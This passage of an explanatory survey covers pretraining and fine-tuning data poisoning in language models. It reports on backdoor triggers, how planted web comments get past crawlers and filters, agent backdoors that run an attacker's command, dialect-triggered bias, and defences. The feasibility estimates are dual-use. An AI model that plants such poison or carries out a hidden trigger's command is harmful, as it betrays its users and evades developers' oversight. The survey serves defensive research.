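Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed differed between runs for reasons the team could not establish.

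Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples the attack needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way.

These are very simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is far from stealing a user's data, and that leading models are much larger than any in the experiment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. They trained no model from scratch on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than production models use. Training on clean data weakens a backdoor, so 250 documents might not be enough in a much longer run.

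### Why a small share can be enough

A model that learns its own features may be easier to attack than older security estimates assume. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a share π of the examples. The strength α is the distance by which the trigger shifts an input. For two kinds of model, the required strength is

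fixed features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

learned features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker's share of the corpus falls to a hundredth of its original size, a model with fixed features requires a trigger ten times as strong, while a model that learns its features requires one only about three times as strong. Planted examples affect the first kind of model only by shifting the average input. The second kind can develop a detector for the trigger, whose response rises much faster as the trigger gets stronger.

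The formulas are exact only for a toy classifier with a single artificial neuron, though small neural networks trained on images showed the same ordering. The formulas also don't predict that the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as the corpus grows. If the clean corpus grows twentyfold and the number of planted documents stays the same, the second formula requires a trigger about twice as strong. An attack could keep working at that scale if its trigger was already stronger than necessary, but there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a phrase.

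### When the share matters

Poisoning can also damage a model's general quality, and here theory describes the effect in terms of share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupt:

damage = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

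The exponent a determines how fast the damage falls as the poisoned share ε shrinks. In a smooth model it should be 2. A model trained on clean data is at a minimum of the loss, and poison moves its parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage.

The team's own language models did not fit this. Their exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The proposed explanation is that some rare examples carry far more information than typical ones. Suppose the chance that an example's weight exceeds t is t^(−q), and the learner limits the influence of any single example to a cap τ. A low cap throws away what the rare examples teach, while a high cap gives the poison more influence. The damage then depends on how much clean data the model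 has for each thing it must learn:

scarce data: damage ≈ K × τ^(−q) + C × ε × τ²

ample data: damage ≈ (A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × ε × τ)²

In each formula, the first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from the poison. K, C, A and B are constants. Choosing the cap that minimises the damage gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) for scarce data and 2 − 2/q for ample data. With q = 2, the results are:

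| Case | Exponent | Damage left after cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | 1/10,000 |
| Ample data | 1 | 1/100 |
| Scarce data | 0.5 | 1/10 |

When data is scarce, each feature of the problem has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. Reducing ε makes this less frequent but no less harmful. When data is ample, every feature has many clean examples, which dilute the poisoned ones.

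These exact results apply to an artificial regression problem, and their link to language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues do not establish. Their experiments also poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do. The theory doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor barely changes performance on clean text.

The scarce-data case suggests why a backdoor might depend on the number of planted documents. If a trigger rarely appears in clean text, adding more clean text does little to counter what the model has learned about it. But a false claim about a popular subject competes with all the other text about that subject, so its share of that text should matter more. Mohri and colleagues' calculation about contradictory web pages works this way.

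The success of some planted preferences also depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted one preference through fine-tuning and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. An attacker would need to supply a large part of the dataset, which is more plausible for a data contractor than for a stranger on the web.

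### Whether planted text reaches training

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the corpus. A real attacker has to get text past the crawler, the extraction program and the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages through public comments:

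P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the previous stage. The team checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, it simulated the attack by replacing comments in saved copies. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The team then applied the filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% got through all three. The full calculation is

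0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection, 0.067%. Planted comments did not greatly change a page's chances, since pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try to plant text on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 planted documents into a corpus. Graf and colleagues consider that number feasible for an automated campaign. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. The team found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots, because web pages load advertisements separately from their own text.

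The estimate is probably too high for live websites. It counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, but many sites require an account, and moderators and spam filters remove some posts. It also covers only one set of training data filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

The planted comments are also only roughly comparable to the 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text. The comments that survived were readable questions and answers rather than gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments on otherwise normal pages can plant a backdoor.

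### What instruction tuning removes

To see what such comments could do, Graf and colleagues pretrained models on web text with a small amount of planted text that favoured one of two competing companies or products. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and conversations. The table shows how far the planted text shifted the models' preferences, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size:

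| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.01% planted, before | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining shifts in the larger models are too small to support firm conclusions, because each score comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies or products.

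The results before fine-tuning also show that the amount of planted text can matter more than its share of the corpus, even without a trigger. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's corpus is about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's corpus is about 284,000. Planting these amounts produced shifts of 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, although the shares differed by a factor of ten. With ten times as much planted text in each corpus, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The share may have mattered less because the clean text contained few direct comparisons of the same kind.

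### Planted actions in agents

Poisoned training data is more dangerous in agents because they can run commands as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could make an agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They turned each model into an agent with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

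They gave each agent about 1,000 test requests and tried each one 32 times. The attack counted as successful on a request if the agent produced the command at least once. One trigger was an artificial string, and the other was text that could appear in a user's ordinary work. With the ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the artificial string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

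Counting 32 attempts as one test makes the rates look high but is a reasonable measure of danger if many people use the agent. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the artificial one. Clean models never produced it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

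These attacks used far more than 250 documents. Judging by the size of the smaller sets, 0.1% of this corpus was about half a million. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250 and gave each model a corpus of its own Chinchilla-optimal size or somewhat larger, the ordinary trigger never worked at any of the three model sizes. The table shows the success rates for the artificial trigger, again with 32 attempts per request:

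| Planted text | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 documents | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 documents | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The last row averages three runs, while the others come from single runs. The middle model did worse on average with 0.1% planted text than in its single run with 50,000 documents. Even with identical settings, its success rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The table is too noisy to show whether the number or the share of planted documents matters for this behaviour. It does show that 250 documents, enough to make a base model write gibberish, were not enough to plant a command that survived agent training. The command may be harder to learn, or post-training may have erased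 a weak backdoor.

The effect of model size also differed between the two studies. Larger models lost more of the planted effect during fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiment but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues'. This may be partly because clean conversations can correct a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to train away the response to it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and they did not include a mid-training stage, so the trend may not continue in production models.

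The planted command was also a fixed piece of text. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding agent add a different hidden flaw to each program it edits. It is still unknown whether an attacker could plant such a flexible behaviour through pretraining data.

### A dialect as the trigger

A trigger can also be a way of writing, such as a dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few planted examples that paired African American English with stereotyped replies. Such a backdoor harms people who use the dialect, and they activate it by writing as they normally do.

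Planting 200 examples, 5% of a small dataset, raised toxicity scores for replies to African American English from 0.60 to 23.84 in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.30 to 35.07 in a 3-billion-parameter one. Scores for the same requests in standard American English rose less, from 0.30 to 11.5 in the smaller model and from 0.80 to 4.47 in the larger one.

The results at other settings are erratic. When the same number of planted examples made up 1.31% of a larger dataset, the smaller model scored 66.1 for the dialect and the larger model scored 2.43. The larger model also did worse with 50 planted examples, at 16.58, than with 100 or 200. These scores follow neither the number of planted examples nor their share of the dataset, and Abbas and colleagues report only one score per setting. They conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger model scored much lower at several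 settings.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, also found stereotypes in politely worded replies that the toxicity classifier had rated as mild. A developer who screened only for offensive language could therefore miss the attack.

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning with planted examples, so it doesn't show how much planted text would produce the same bias in pretraining. But African American English is so rare in filtered corpora that planted text could easily make up a large share of a model's training data in the dialect.

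### What filters can and cannot catch

A filter raises the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If 250 must survive and the filter removes 95% of planted documents, the attacker needs the crawler to collect 5,000. This twentyfold increase may not be enough to stop an automated campaign. The same filter would give more protection if the number of documents that must survive grew with the corpus.

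Catching 95% would be hard in any case. Ordinary quality filters are designed to remove junk, and a planted comment can be fluent and on topic. These filters removed most of the pages in Graf and colleagues' simulation, but for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. Filters designed to detect poison have not done well on fine-tuning data either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The filters included anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge, and most found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed the majority. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data, and none consistently removed the preference they had planted.

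Deduplication made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation because it compares whole documents, and a short comment is only a small part of pages that otherwise have nothing in common. A program that searches for repeated passages within documents could catch identical comments, but not ones that make the same claim in different words.

Rewriting web pages with a language model removes some kinds of poison much more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o mini to rephrase each paragraph. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. For text meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Ordinary claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

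Rewriting training text can destroy a backdoor that depends on an unusual string, but most propaganda survives because a good rewriter preserves meaning. Rewriting also protects only the rewritten part of a corpus, which was about a third of the tokens in Roberts and colleagues' best mixture for general web text.

### Where the text came from

A developer can also judge text by who published it and how it reached the corpus. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs should separate comments from the main text of a page, so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare crawls of the same page from different dates and flag new text from users.

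This approach doesn't depend on recognising the poison, so it could work against fluent claims that pass every other filter. But comments and forums contain a lot of informal writing, so dropping them would probably make dialects even rarer in the corpus. A page's address can also be misleading, since most of the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues found was on unrelated sites.

Languages with little text online are harder to protect. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could saturate them more easily. The danger is greatest for claims that contradict clean text, because these languages have less clean text to outweigh them. Developers working in these languages also lose the most when they discard pages from uncertain sources.

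Because no filter can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger, a planted command has to run before it can cause harm. A developer can limit the agent's permissions, isolate it from the rest of the computer, and require a person to approve risky commands. These checks don't help when the planted behaviour is an opinion or a prejudice. In those cases, Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as tracing its data. Their audits detected the attack only some of the time, and did worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.
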